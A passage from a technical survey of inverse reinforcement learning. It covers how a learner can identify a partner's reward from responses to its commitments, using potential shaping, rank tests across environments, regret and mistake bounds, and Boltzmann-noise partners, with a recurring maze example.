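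Their most striking theorem is that one response can narrow the reward down to this class. It assumes that the learner can induce any transition probabilities whatsoever. For a non-constant true reward $r^*$ and $N$ states, $\mathrm{Aff}(r^*)$ is half of a plane in $N$-dimensional space, and the proof designs an environment whose inequalities describe exactly that half-plane:

1. Choose $N-2$ vectors $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_{N-2}$ that are perpendicular to the plane and to one another, and let $\varphi_{N-1}$ be minus their sum. If $\varphi_i^\top r \geq 0$ for all of these, every product must be zero, because together they add up to zero. So $r$ lies in the plane.
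2. Let $\varphi_N$ be $r^*$ with its average subtracted from every entry. The condition $\varphi_N^\top r \geq 0$ keeps the half of the plane where $\lambda_1 \geq 0$.
3. Give the partner two actions. The first leads from every state to a uniformly random state. The second does the same, except that in state $i$ it lowers the probability of each next state by the matching entry of $\varphi_i$. The entries of $\varphi_i$ sum to zero, so after suitable scaling these are still valid probabilities.

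With these transitions, the inequality for state $i$ reduces to $\varphi_i^\top r \geq 0$. Taking the first action in every state is an optimal response, and only rewards in $\mathrm{Aff}(r^*)$ are consistent with it.

However, it is not the only optimal response. The product $\varphi_i^\top r^*$ is exactly zero in every state but one, and in those states the partner is indifferent. Suppose there are ten states and the partner settles each tie by tossing a coin and sticking to the result. Their response then identifies the class only if all nine tosses match, which has a chance of 1 in 256. No design could identify the class without ties. If the partner strictly preferred every action they took, the inequalities would be strict, and any reward close enough to the true one would satisfy them too.

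The construction also requires knowing $r^*$, because the vectors $\varphi_i$ depend on it. The learner can still test a guess $r$. It builds the ideal commitment for $r$, observes the response, and uses linear programming to check whether the feasible set is exactly $\mathrm{Aff}(r)$. If it is, the guess is right, because the true reward is always feasible and must therefore be in $\mathrm{Aff}(r)$. A failed test rules out the guess only if the partner breaks ties the way the construction needs.

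Kleine Büning and colleagues call the ability to create any environment a very strong assumption. In Maze-Maker, the learner would need each push to send the cart to a nearly random cell anywhere on the grid, which no pattern of doors can do. They add that cooperation rarely requires knowing the reward so precisely, since the same commitment can also be best under rewards outside $\mathrm{Aff}(r^*)$.

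### Guessing a reward and acting on it

Their algorithm for a perfect partner needs no special environments. In each episode, the learner:

1. commits to a policy $\pi^1_t$, starting from an arbitrary one;
2. observes the partner's whole policy $\pi^2_t$;
3. adds the new inequalities to those from earlier episodes;
4. draws a random vector $c$ with one entry per state;
5. finds the reward $r_t$ on the simplex that maximises $c^\top r$ subject to all the inequalities, and draws a new $c$ if the result is the constant reward;
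6. computes the best joint policy for $r_t$ and takes its own half of that policy as the next commitment.

Step 5 is a linear program whose solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, so the learner jumps between extreme explanations of what it has seen. Kleine Büning and colleagues found that drawing $c$ at random improved exploration, though their proof doesn't rely on it. Step 6 depends on the partner being perfect. If the learner plays its half of the best joint policy, a perfect partner does at least as well as it would by playing the other half, so the pair achieve the best possible value.

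This method needs much less computation than the Bayesian random walk. After 20 episodes in Maze-Maker, the learner solves one linear program with 392 unknowns and 23,520 inequalities, and then one planning problem. In simulated mazes, its regret fell markedly within a few episodes.

The learner acts as though its current guess were true, and it discards the guess only when the partner does something inconsistent with it. Because the learner never experiments on purpose, whether it eventually cooperates well depends on whether the partner's behavior happens to contradict its bad guesses.

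### How mild the assumptions are

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average regret tends to zero with probability 1 under two assumptions, which they call mild. The first is that the partner responds optimally and chooses uniformly at random among equally good policies. The second is that if a joint policy is optimal under some non-constant reward $r$ but suboptimal under the true reward, then at least one of the partner's truly optimal responses to the learner's half of that policy is suboptimal under $r$. This means that if a wrong guess about the reward would lead the learner to commit to a bad policy, the partner might respond in a way that the guess rules out.

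The rest of the proof is a counting argument. For a given commitment, the possible rewards fall into finitely many groups, and all rewards in a group make the same set of responses optimal. Whenever a wrong guess leads to a bad commitment, there is some chance that the partner's response contradicts the guess, which rules out every reward in its group. There are finitely many deterministic commitments and finitely many groups for each, so eventually no such guesses remain.

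The assumption about misleading rewards fails easily. Suppose the partner starts in a room worth nothing, with a door to a west room worth 1 point per step and another to an east room worth 2. The partner cannot leave either side room, and the learner can open only one door at a time. If the learner guesses that the reward is in the west, it opens the west door, and the partner goes through as the learner expected, because 1 point is better than none. After trying each door once, the learner knows only that both side rooms are at least as good as the start. From then on, the random objective selects "all the reward is in the west" and "all the reward is in the east" equally often, so the learner keeps opening the wrong door in half of all episodes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the west door is worth 9 and the east door 18, so the average regret settles at 4.5.

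Under the protocol, the learner could solve the problem in one episode by committing to open one of the two doors at random at every step, because the partner would then keep pushing east. But this commitment is never optimal under either of the algorithm's guesses, so the algorithm never tries it. The assumption is most plausible when the learner's commitments leave the partner real alternatives, and it fails when the learner's choice removes the option that would have corrected the learner.

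Random tie-breaking matters when only some of the partner's optimal responses would expose an error. It is enough for every optimal response to have some minimum probability, even if the probabilities are unequal. A person who always turns left when two routes are equally good fails this condition and may never give the response that would correct the learner.

The proposition also gives no rate. Its proof relies on a count of policies, and the partner in Maze-Maker has $4^{392}$ deterministic ones, or about $10^{236}$. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave open whether useful upper and lower bounds on regret exist, and they expect any such bounds to depend on how much the learner can influence the transitions.

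### Ten demonstrations by binary search

Explicit rates are available for a related problem. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward for each task into $\theta_*$, which is specific to the person and stays the same across tasks, and $R_t$, which is specific to the task and known to the learner. In the paper's driving example, $R_t$ might reward completing a parallel park, and $\theta_*$ would reward the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The partner acts optimally for the sum $\theta_* + R_t$.

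Because part of the reward is known, two candidates for $\theta_*$ produce the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. The learner can therefore measure the scale of the reward, which it cannot learn from any commitment in the maze. Amin and colleagues remove the constant by setting the reward of one reference state to zero, and they assume that every other entry of $\theta_*$ lies between −1 and 1.

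If the learner can choose the tasks, it can use binary search to find the partner's reward $\theta_*(s)$ for each state. In every state except the reference state, the partner can either stay forever or move to the reference state and remain there, where the total reward is zero. A perfect partner stays in state $s$ if $\theta_*(s) + R_t(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. Suppose $\theta_*(s) = 0.3$. With $R_t(s) = 0$ the partner stays, so $\theta_*(s)$ is between 0 and 1. With $R_t(s) = -0.5$ they leave, which narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5. With $R_t(s) = -0.25$ they stay, which narrows it to between 0.25 and 0.5.

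Each demonstration halves the range, so the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$. Ten are enough for an error of 0.001, since $2^{-10}$ is just under that. The number needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because every demonstration shows the partner's behaviour from all of them and gives a separate yes-or-no answer about each. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly longer proof handles the case where $R_t$ is always zero and the learner can vary only the environment.

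The search cannot recover from an error. If the partner answers the first question in the example incorrectly, the learner restricts $\theta_*(s)$ to between −1 and 0, and its estimate will always be at least 0.3 away from the true value.

### Mistakes when nature picks the tasks

Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks, which may come from an adversary. For each task the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's discounted average reward per step is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, the partner counts a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner may never identify $\theta_*$, since it could be given the same task every time, but in that case one demonstration would be enough for it to get the task right from then on.

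The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains $\theta_*$ and acts as though the centre $c_t$ were the truth. Let $x$ be the share of discounted time its policy spends in each state, and $x^*$ the same for the demonstration. After a mistake, the learner knows that

$$(\theta_* + R_t)^\top(x^* - x) > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad (c_t + R_t)^\top(x^* - x) \leq 0.$$

Subtracting cancels the task reward and leaves $(\theta_* - c_t)^\top(x^* - x) > \varepsilon$. The learner can therefore discard the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of its centre, and it draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the remaining half. A small region around $\theta_*$ survives every cut, which limits how often this can happen. With $d$ unknown entries, the number of mistakes is at most

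$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon} = O\!\left(d^2 \log\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1,571. It is large because the new ellipsoid extends well beyond the half it encloses, so in ten dimensions a mistake is guaranteed to shrink the volume by only about 4%. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is the number of features, and the bound does not depend on the number of states.

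Any algorithm's mistake bound must depend on $d$. In the lower bound of Amin and colleagues, each task tests one entry of $\theta_*$, with the task reward set so that the learner has roughly an even chance of being wrong. Testing all $d$ entries at about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ levels of precision forces $\Omega(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$ mistakes. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their calculation guarantees only about a dozen mistakes, far below the upper bound of 1,571. Much of the gap comes from using ellipsoids. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, instead cut through the centre of gravity of a set of remaining candidates, which is harder to compute but divides the volume into two comparable parts. In the argument above, such cuts would reduce $d^2$ to $d$.

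Between these extremes, the environment may be fixed while the learner chooses the task rewards. Amin and colleagues let the learner set $R_t = -c_t$, where $c_t$ is its current estimate of $\theta_*$. If the estimate were correct, every policy would be equally good, so any preference the partner shows reveals an error in it. After $O(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon))$ tasks the learner can identify $\theta_*$, with an accuracy that depends on how much the available policies differ in how often they visit each state. If these visit frequencies don't differ along some direction, the learner cannot learn anything about $\theta_*$ in that direction.

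The last result replaces complete policies with single trajectories. When the learner takes a clearly bad action, the partner takes over from that state, because a fresh run from the start might never reach it. The learner averages over a batch of these corrections before each cut, which raises the bound on mistakes to roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Finite total loss

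Counting mistakes ignores losses smaller than $\varepsilon$, which can still add up. Gollapudi and colleagues bound the total loss over $T$ rounds by $O(d\log T)$ in a setting modelled on a map service. In each round, the service receives a set of routes, recommends one, and then learns which route the user considers best. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, achieve the same bound with a method whose computation per round does not grow with $T$.

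Gollapudi and colleagues also had an algorithm whose total loss is bounded by $\exp(O(d\log d))$, which does not depend on $T$ but is exponential in $d$. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give an efficient algorithm whose total loss stays below about $21d$ however long the interaction lasts, when the hidden preferences and the options are vectors of length at most 1. An AI system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main proof from a single prompt. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowered the total to $O(\sqrt{d})$, the best possible order, but without a practical running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) then reached the same order with an efficient algorithm. Even with a finite total loss, the learner could keep making ever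 smaller mistakes forever.

These bounds also weaken gradually as the partner's errors grow. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, proves a bound of $O(\sqrt{d} + d^{1/4}\sqrt{D_T})$ on the total relative to the partner's actual choices, where $D_T$ is the value the partner loses through errors.

None of this fills the gap left by the no-regret proposition, because the map service learns the user's favourite among all the routes it could have recommended, while a partner in the maze shows only their best response to the doors that are open. If the learner could recommend the west room, it would see a partner who prefers the east room go east, but when it opens only the west door, it sees that same partner walk west.

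## What responses in several environments reveal about the reward

When the learner knows $\beta$ and the partner's whole policy, it can calculate the exact differences between action values. In Maze-Maker, this gives 1,176 equations, where a perfect partner's policy would give 1,176 inequalities. If the reward may depend on the partner's actions as well as on states, it has 4 × 392 = 1,568 unknowns, so the equations leave 392 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

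### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what those leftover unknowns are. They write the reward as $r(s,b)$ and study the entropy-regularised partner, whose value $V(s)$ is the soft maximum of the Q-values. The policy is then $\pi(b \mid s) = \exp(\beta(Q(s,b) - V(s)))$, so $Q(s,b) = V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(b \mid s)$. The Q-value is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Equating the two and writing $v$ for the value function gives

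$$r(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(b \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,b)\, v(s').$$

The policy determines the first term but does not constrain $v$. If we choose an arbitrary number $v(s)$ for each state and build a reward from the formula, the immediate reward plus the discounted next value is $v(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(b \mid s)$. The soft maximum of this over actions is $v(s)$, because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the equation that defines the partner's value under this reward. That equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the partner's value and $\pi$ is the partner's policy.

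For example, take two rooms, west and east, and a floor plan in which a push to the east always puts the cart in the east room and a push to the west always puts it in the west room. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and compare two rewards:

| | West room, push east | West room, push west | East room, push east | East room, push west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the east room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes pushing east | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

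Under the first reward, the east room is worth 1 more than the west room. A push to the east gets the cart there one step later, so it is worth 0.9 more than a push to the west. Under the second reward, both rooms are equally good and pushing east earns 0.9. At $\beta = 4$, a partner with either reward pushes east 97% of the time from either room, so we cannot tell which reward the partner has, however many pushes we watch.

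The second reward is the first plus $\varphi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s')]$, where $\varphi$ is 0 in the west room and −1 in the east room. Changes of this form are called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up reinforcement learning without changing the best behaviour. The formula above implies that two rewards give this partner the same policy in an environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

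### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose the learner now swaps where the doors lead, so that pushing east leads to the west room and pushing west leads to the east room. A partner who likes the east room pushes west 97% of the time, while one who likes pushing east still pushes east as often as before. A single push now gives a likelihood ratio of about 37 to 1 between the two explanations.

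Changing the discount factor can also help tell the two partners apart. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.5 on the original floor plan, a push to the east is worth only 0.5 more to the partner who likes the east room but still 0.9 more to the one who likes pushing. The learner can't make a person less patient, but ending episodes early has the same effect. A partner with $\gamma = 0.9$ who expects each episode to continue with probability 5/9 at every step should act as though $\gamma$ were 0.5.

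In general, the formula for $r$ must give the same reward in both environments. Subtracting one version from the other removes $r$ and leaves a linear equation in the two value functions for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,b)\, w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma} \sum_{s'} \tilde{\mathcal{P}}(s' \mid s,b)\, \tilde{w}(s') \quad \text{for all } s, b$$

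holds only when at least one of $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ is constant. They prove that two policies from such a pair identify the reward up to an added constant, which is the best any learner can do by watching.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this definition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\mathcal{P}_b$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}_b$ be the transition matrices of the two environments when the partner always takes action $b$. Each action gives a block with $I - \gamma\mathcal{P}_b$ and $I - \tilde{\gamma}\tilde{\mathcal{P}}_b$ side by side, and stacking the blocks for all the actions gives a single matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

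With two rooms the required rank is 3. For the original and crossed floor plans, ordering the rows as in the table, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 1 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 0.1 & -0.9 & 1 \\ -0.9 & 1 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of the outer two rows equals the sum of the middle two, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, and the pair passes.

The rank depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors. A learner that knows these can therefore check a pair of commitments before the partner has responded to either. Most pairs of unrelated environments seem to pass. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 cells paired with a noisier version of itself also passed.

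Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to one exact policy with discount factor $\gamma = 0.95$ in a random environment with ten states and five actions. The fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but it was wrong. When they added the policy for $\gamma = 0.25$, the fit recovered the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error.

### Environments that differ without helping

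Two environments can differ substantially and still fail the test. In the first of these floor plans, the cart obeys each push with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes to the opposite room. In the second, the cart is sluggish:

| Probability of being in the east room next | West room, push east | West room, push west | East room, push east | East room, push west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable cart | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
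| Sluggish cart | 0.44 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The partner in the earlier example earns 1 per step in the east room. With the unreliable cart, being in the east room is worth 1 more than being in the west room, and pushing east instead of west raises the chance of getting there by 0.8. The push is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. With the sluggish cart, the push raises that chance by only 0.44, but the cart tends to stay where it is, so being in the east room is worth about 1.82 more. The push is worth 0.9 × 0.44 × 1.82 ≈ 0.72 again. In both environments, this partner behaves exactly like one who gets 0.72 for every push to the east. The matrix has rank 2, so the learner needs a third environment, such as the crossed doors.

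Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward up to a constant if part of the state evolves independently of the partner's actions and the rest of the state. For example, if the maze has a day and a night, the partner may enjoy every daytime step more, but their behaviour can't reveal this preference because nothing they do changes when morning comes.

Maze-Maker also allows changes to the reward that the learner cannot detect. Suppose we add 0.1 to the reward of every state in which all three prizes remain, except the three states where the pair collect the first prize, which get an extra 1 instead. If they collect it at step $T$, the discounted bonus is $(1 - 0.9^T) + 0.9^T = 1$. It is also 1 if they never collect it. Because the bonus is the same for every policy and every pattern of doors, the learner cannot detect it and is not harmed by missing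 it.

### How potential shaping compares with other ambiguities

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify data by the changes to the reward that would leave the data the same. They allow the reward $R(s,b,s')$ to depend on the next state too, which adds another ambiguity. They call it S′-redistribution: moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. Their results for one environment include the following:

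| What the learner knows | What it cannot determine |
|---|---|
| The optimal Q-values | S′-redistribution |
| The policy of either kind of Boltzmann partner | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| The distribution of that partner's trajectories | The same, and any reward on transitions that can never occur |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

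If the partner can reach every state, each row leaves at least as much about the reward undetermined as the row above it. Any of the four is enough to compute the best policy in the same environment, but the differences may matter for other uses.

The second row covers both Boltzmann models, but Cao and colleagues prove their theorems only for the entropy-regularised partner. Rolland and colleagues extend theirs to other strongly convex penalties in place of entropy, but not to the softmax over optimal Q-values. The rank condition also applies to the softmax partner. For that partner, the highest Q-value in a state is the state's value, so the formula for $r$ changes only in its first term, which becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\pi(b \mid s)/\max_{b'}\pi(b' \mid s)\right)$. The learner knows this term as well. The two-environment result therefore applies to the simulated partner in Maze-Maker,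 provided the learner knows $\beta$. If it doesn't, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

Letting rewards depend on the next state shows which kinds of shaping can fail when the environment changes. A reward of 0.9 for arriving in the east room is a shaped version of a reward of 1 for being there, and the two agree in every environment with the same discount factor. A reward of 0.9 for pushing east matches them only while every push east leads to the east room, because it credits the action with a reward that depends on the action's result.

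Suppose a learner knows the exact Q-values in one environment and nothing else about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that in a second environment, these data are compatible with any expected reward for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If rewards had the form $r(s,b)$, the exact Q-values would determine the reward completely.

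### Assuming more about the reward

The learner can also reduce the ambiguity by ruling out some rewards in advance. If the reward depends only on the state, as in the original Maze-Maker problem, one environment may be enough. In the two-room example, this assumption rules out the possibility that the human likes pushing east, and a value gap of 0.9 implies that the reward per step is exactly 1 higher in the east room.

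Cao and colleagues give an exact test for whether a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if the partner could reach either of them in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if these links connect all the states. A chessboard where every push moves the cart one square fails this test, because the cart alternates between black and white squares whatever the partner does. Adding $c$ to every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every white one therefore changes no decision. A locked door fixes this, because the partner can then choose between moving to the next square and staying put.

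A milder assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes outside its control. The model has 400 states, and observing the firm under two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly, with no unknown constant.

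Preferring sparse rewards, those with mostly zero entries, helps only if the true reward is sparser than all its shaped versions, which depends on the environment as well as on the partner. This preference sounds natural for a maze with a few prizes, but it doesn't settle the two-room example. There, "likes the east room" and "likes pushing east" each have two non-zero entries, and no reward consistent with the partner's behaviour has fewer.

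Each of these assumptions could be wrong without the learner finding out. For example, if a partner enjoys pushing east, a learner that allows only state rewards will conclude that they want to be in the east room, and their responses in a single floor plan will never show that this is wrong.

### Rewards that transfer without being fully known

A learner that will only face certain mazes does not need to resolve ambiguities in the reward that make no difference in those mazes. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank test for whether two environments generalise to a third, meaning that watching the partner in the third would rule out no further rewards. Any reward that fits the partner's behaviour in the first two then gives an optimal policy in the third.

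They tried this on a grid with wind, which blew the agent an extra step in a random direction. The agent can't control the wind, so the reward is never fully identifiable. But after four environments with different wind patterns, a fifth added no information. A policy trained on the recovered reward was also optimal under a wind pattern that the demonstrators had never faced. The investment model also passed the test for a much more volatile third environment, even though its rank fell short.

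These tests assume that the learner knows the partner's policies exactly, and they can mislead badly when it doesn't. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the demonstrator earns 1 per step in one of them. In both observed environments, the demonstrator has almost no control over which state comes next. The two environments together still pass the rank test because one action shifts the odds very slightly. The opposite reward, a penalty of 1 in the good state, explains the behaviour almost as well as the true reward. In a third environment, where the demonstrator has control, acting on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 points.

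Instead of asking only whether the environments differ, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure by how much. In each environment, the possible shaping changes form a subspace of the space of rewards. The subspaces for two environments always share the constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The next angle, $\theta$, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. If the recovered reward makes the partner's behaviour in both environments optimal to within $\hat{\varepsilon}$, then acting on it in any environment loses at most

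$$\frac{C\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the problem.

In the two-room world, the original and crossed floor plans are at an angle of about 84°. Suppose that, instead of crossing the doors, the learner makes them stick, so that an attempt to change rooms succeeds with probability 0.5. The original and sticking floor plans also pass the rank test, but the angle between them is only 2.7°, which makes the bound about 800 times weaker. When the doors stick, a partner who likes the east room pushes east 96.3% of the time and one who likes pushing east does so 97.3% of the time, so the learner needs around 2,000 pushes to learn as much as it would from one push with crossed doors.

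The guarantee is of limited practical use because the constant $C$ can be very large. For the entropy-regularised partner, it includes the number of actions raised to the power $2 + 1/(1-\gamma)$. With four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor alone is about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the bound as a worst case, and their 2024 experiments support the trend it predicts but not its size. They recovered rewards from demonstrators facing north and east winds, then tested those rewards under a south wind and on a windless grid with the action labels shifted. The rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

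A reward learned in a single environment can also transfer, but only to similar environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss using the largest angle between the old and new environments' subspaces, which is small when the transition probabilities are close. The guarantee is therefore useful if a door starts to stick slightly more often, but not if the learner moves a door, because that changes some transition probabilities a lot.

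Villin and colleagues extend this reasoning to a learner with a fixed set of environments. Each environment reveals the reward along certain directions, and together they reveal the span of those directions. As the number of demonstrations grows, the learner's loss tends to zero in every environment in the set. In an environment outside the set, some loss may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees, because behaviour there can depend on a direction that the set doesn't reveal.

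### Choosing for the worst case

If the learner has to act while several rewards still fit, it needs some way to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and then act as if it were true. They propose choosing the action, policy or prediction $x$ whose loss is smallest under the least favourable feasible reward:

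$$\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathcal{L}(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. They call the resulting value the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is small, the learner can go ahead despite the ambiguity. If it is large, the learner needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

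Suppose the learner has watched the partner only on the original floor plan, has narrowed the reward to the two in the first table, and must now steer the cart with the doors crossed, starting in the west room. Always pushing west earns 9 if the partner likes the east room and 0 if they like pushing east. Always pushing east does the reverse. Whatever the learner does, its values under the two rewards add up to 9, so it minimizes its worst-case loss by tossing a coin at every step, which loses 4.5 under either reward. On the original floor plan, the same data have an uninformativeness of zero, because always pushing east is optimal under both rewards.

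The worst-case rule leads the learner to toss a coin because it ignores how likely each explanation is. Few people care about pushing east for its own sake, and a learner that gave this explanation a probability of 5% would always push west, with an expected loss of 0.45. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that the learner has no probabilities over the feasible set. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the rule to one kind of task, estimating how strongly the partner prefers one policy to another.

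If the task is to report a single reward, the safest answer is the one that minimizes the greatest distance to any feasible reward. This answer may itself be ruled out by the data.

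## Why a noisy partner can be easier to learn from

If a partner with β = 8 goes east 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, so east is better by 2/8 = 0.25. A perfect partner would always go east, however small the gap, so the learner couldn't tell how large it was. With the noisy partner, the learner can estimate the gap by repeating the same situation, and about 60 responses give a standard error of 0.05.

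A perfect partner is still the better source if the learner can design the right questions. With the adjustable gambles described earlier, four perfect answers are enough to locate a value between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. A noisy partner is better when the learner cannot set up such finely graded choices or doesn't know how to find them.

### Recovering a table of payoffs

Wu and colleagues study this advantage in one-shot games where the learner has $m$ actions and the partner has $n$. The partner receives $v_{ij}$, a number between 0 and 1, when the learner takes action $i$ and the partner takes action $j$. The learner commits to probabilities $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ over its actions, so action $j$ has expected value $\sum_i x_i v_{ij}$ for the partner. The partner then chooses an action by applying the Boltzmann formula to these expected values.

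Suppose first that the learner sees the exact response probabilities. Each commitment then gives $n-1$ gaps between the values of the partner's actions. No response can reveal a constant added to a whole row of the table, because the partner receives that constant whatever they do. That leaves $m(n-1)$ unknowns, and any $m$ linearly independent commitments give exactly that many equations. The learner therefore needs only $m$ commitments, however many actions the partner has.

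The simplest method is to play each of the $m$ actions with certainty and use the log-odds of the partner's responses to compute the reward gaps in that action's row of the table.

The missing row constants don't matter here, because the learner already knows its own separate payoff table. They would matter if the two agents shared their payoffs. Suppose the learner's first action gives both agents 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the partner's choice, and its second gives them 0.2 or 0.1. The partner responds the same way to both actions, so the learner cannot tell that the first is much better. In a task with many steps, the partner's earlier choices may reveal the difference, but a one-shot game has none.

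Noisy responses also reveal the value of actions that a perfect partner would never take. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the partner gets 0.9 from its first action and 1 from its second, whatever the learner does. A perfect partner always takes the second, so the learner should choose action A, which earns it 1.1, over action B, which earns it 0.9. But a partner with β = 8 takes the first action 31% of the time, and the learner then loses 99 with A or gains 100 with B. On average, against this partner, A loses about 30 and B gains about 32.

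### How many responses it takes

In practice, the learner usually sees one action at a time and has to estimate the probabilities from counts. Wu and colleagues prove that it can recover the table, apart from the row constants, with an average error of about $\varepsilon/\beta$ per entry and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, from a number of responses of order

$$\frac{m \log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

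Here $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any action by the partner under the commitments the learner uses. The rarest actions determine how many responses the learner needs, because it sees them least often. With $N$ responses to a commitment, the relative error in the frequency of an action with probability $\rho$ is about $1/\sqrt{\rho N}$. A 10% error in a probability changes the log-odds by about 0.1, and dividing by β converts that into an error in payoffs.

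For $m = n = 10$, $\rho = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 76,000 responses, ignoring constant factors. At β = 8, the average error is then about 0.0125. A person who responded every ten seconds would need 211 hours.

Even 76,000 is optimistic, because $\rho$, the smallest of the ten probabilities, can be 0.1 only if the partner chooses uniformly at random. If one action is worth 0.5 more than the other nine, $\rho$ falls to 0.016 and the number rises to about 480,000. Accepting an average error of 0.05 reduces the 76,000 to about 4,750, which would still take one person 13 hours.

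These numbers are more practical for an online shop than for a household robot. Wu and colleagues suggest that a platform could observe how its customers respond as a group to a few prices. But if customers want different things, the frequencies mix several payoff tables, and the fitted table may not describe any individual customer. A learner with a single partner needs stronger assumptions about the payoffs, so that it has fewer than 90 gaps to estimate.

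### From payoff errors to a good commitment

A small error in the payoff table can lead to a bad commitment. A perfect partner who is almost indifferent between two actions may choose the one the learner did not expect, and the learner's own payoff may then drop sharply. Wu and colleagues measure how far the learner can move the partner away from such ties with the inducibility gap:

$$\sigma(V) = \min_{j}\, \max_{x}\, \min_{j' \neq j}\; \sum_i x_i\,(v_{ij} - v_{ij'}).$$

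For each partner action $j$, the learner finds the commitment that makes $j$ better than every alternative by the widest margin. The inducibility gap is the smallest of these margins. If the partner gets 1 for matching the learner's action and 0 otherwise, the gap is 1. In the example with payoffs of 0.9 and 1, the gap is −0.1 because no commitment makes the first action best.

If the errors in the table add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and the estimated table has an inducibility gap $\sigma$ above $5\varepsilon$, the learner can compute the best commitment for the estimated table and mix in a small share, about $3\varepsilon/\sigma$, of the commitment that most strongly favours the intended response. This makes the intended response the partner's best response under the true payoffs too, and the learner loses at most $6\varepsilon/(\sigma - 2\varepsilon)$ compared with the best commitment.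 The guarantee assumes that the partner responds perfectly to the final commitment, even though the learner estimated the payoffs from noisy responses.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.125. In a ten-by-ten game, a total error of 0.01 means an average error of 0.0001 per entry, which would take more than a billion responses to reach at β = 8 and $\rho = 0.1$. But the proof requires only that the largest single error be below 0.01, and the counting argument bounds the error in each entry separately. Under that requirement, about 119,000 responses are enough, again ignoring constant factors.

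### Exponential searches with a perfect partner

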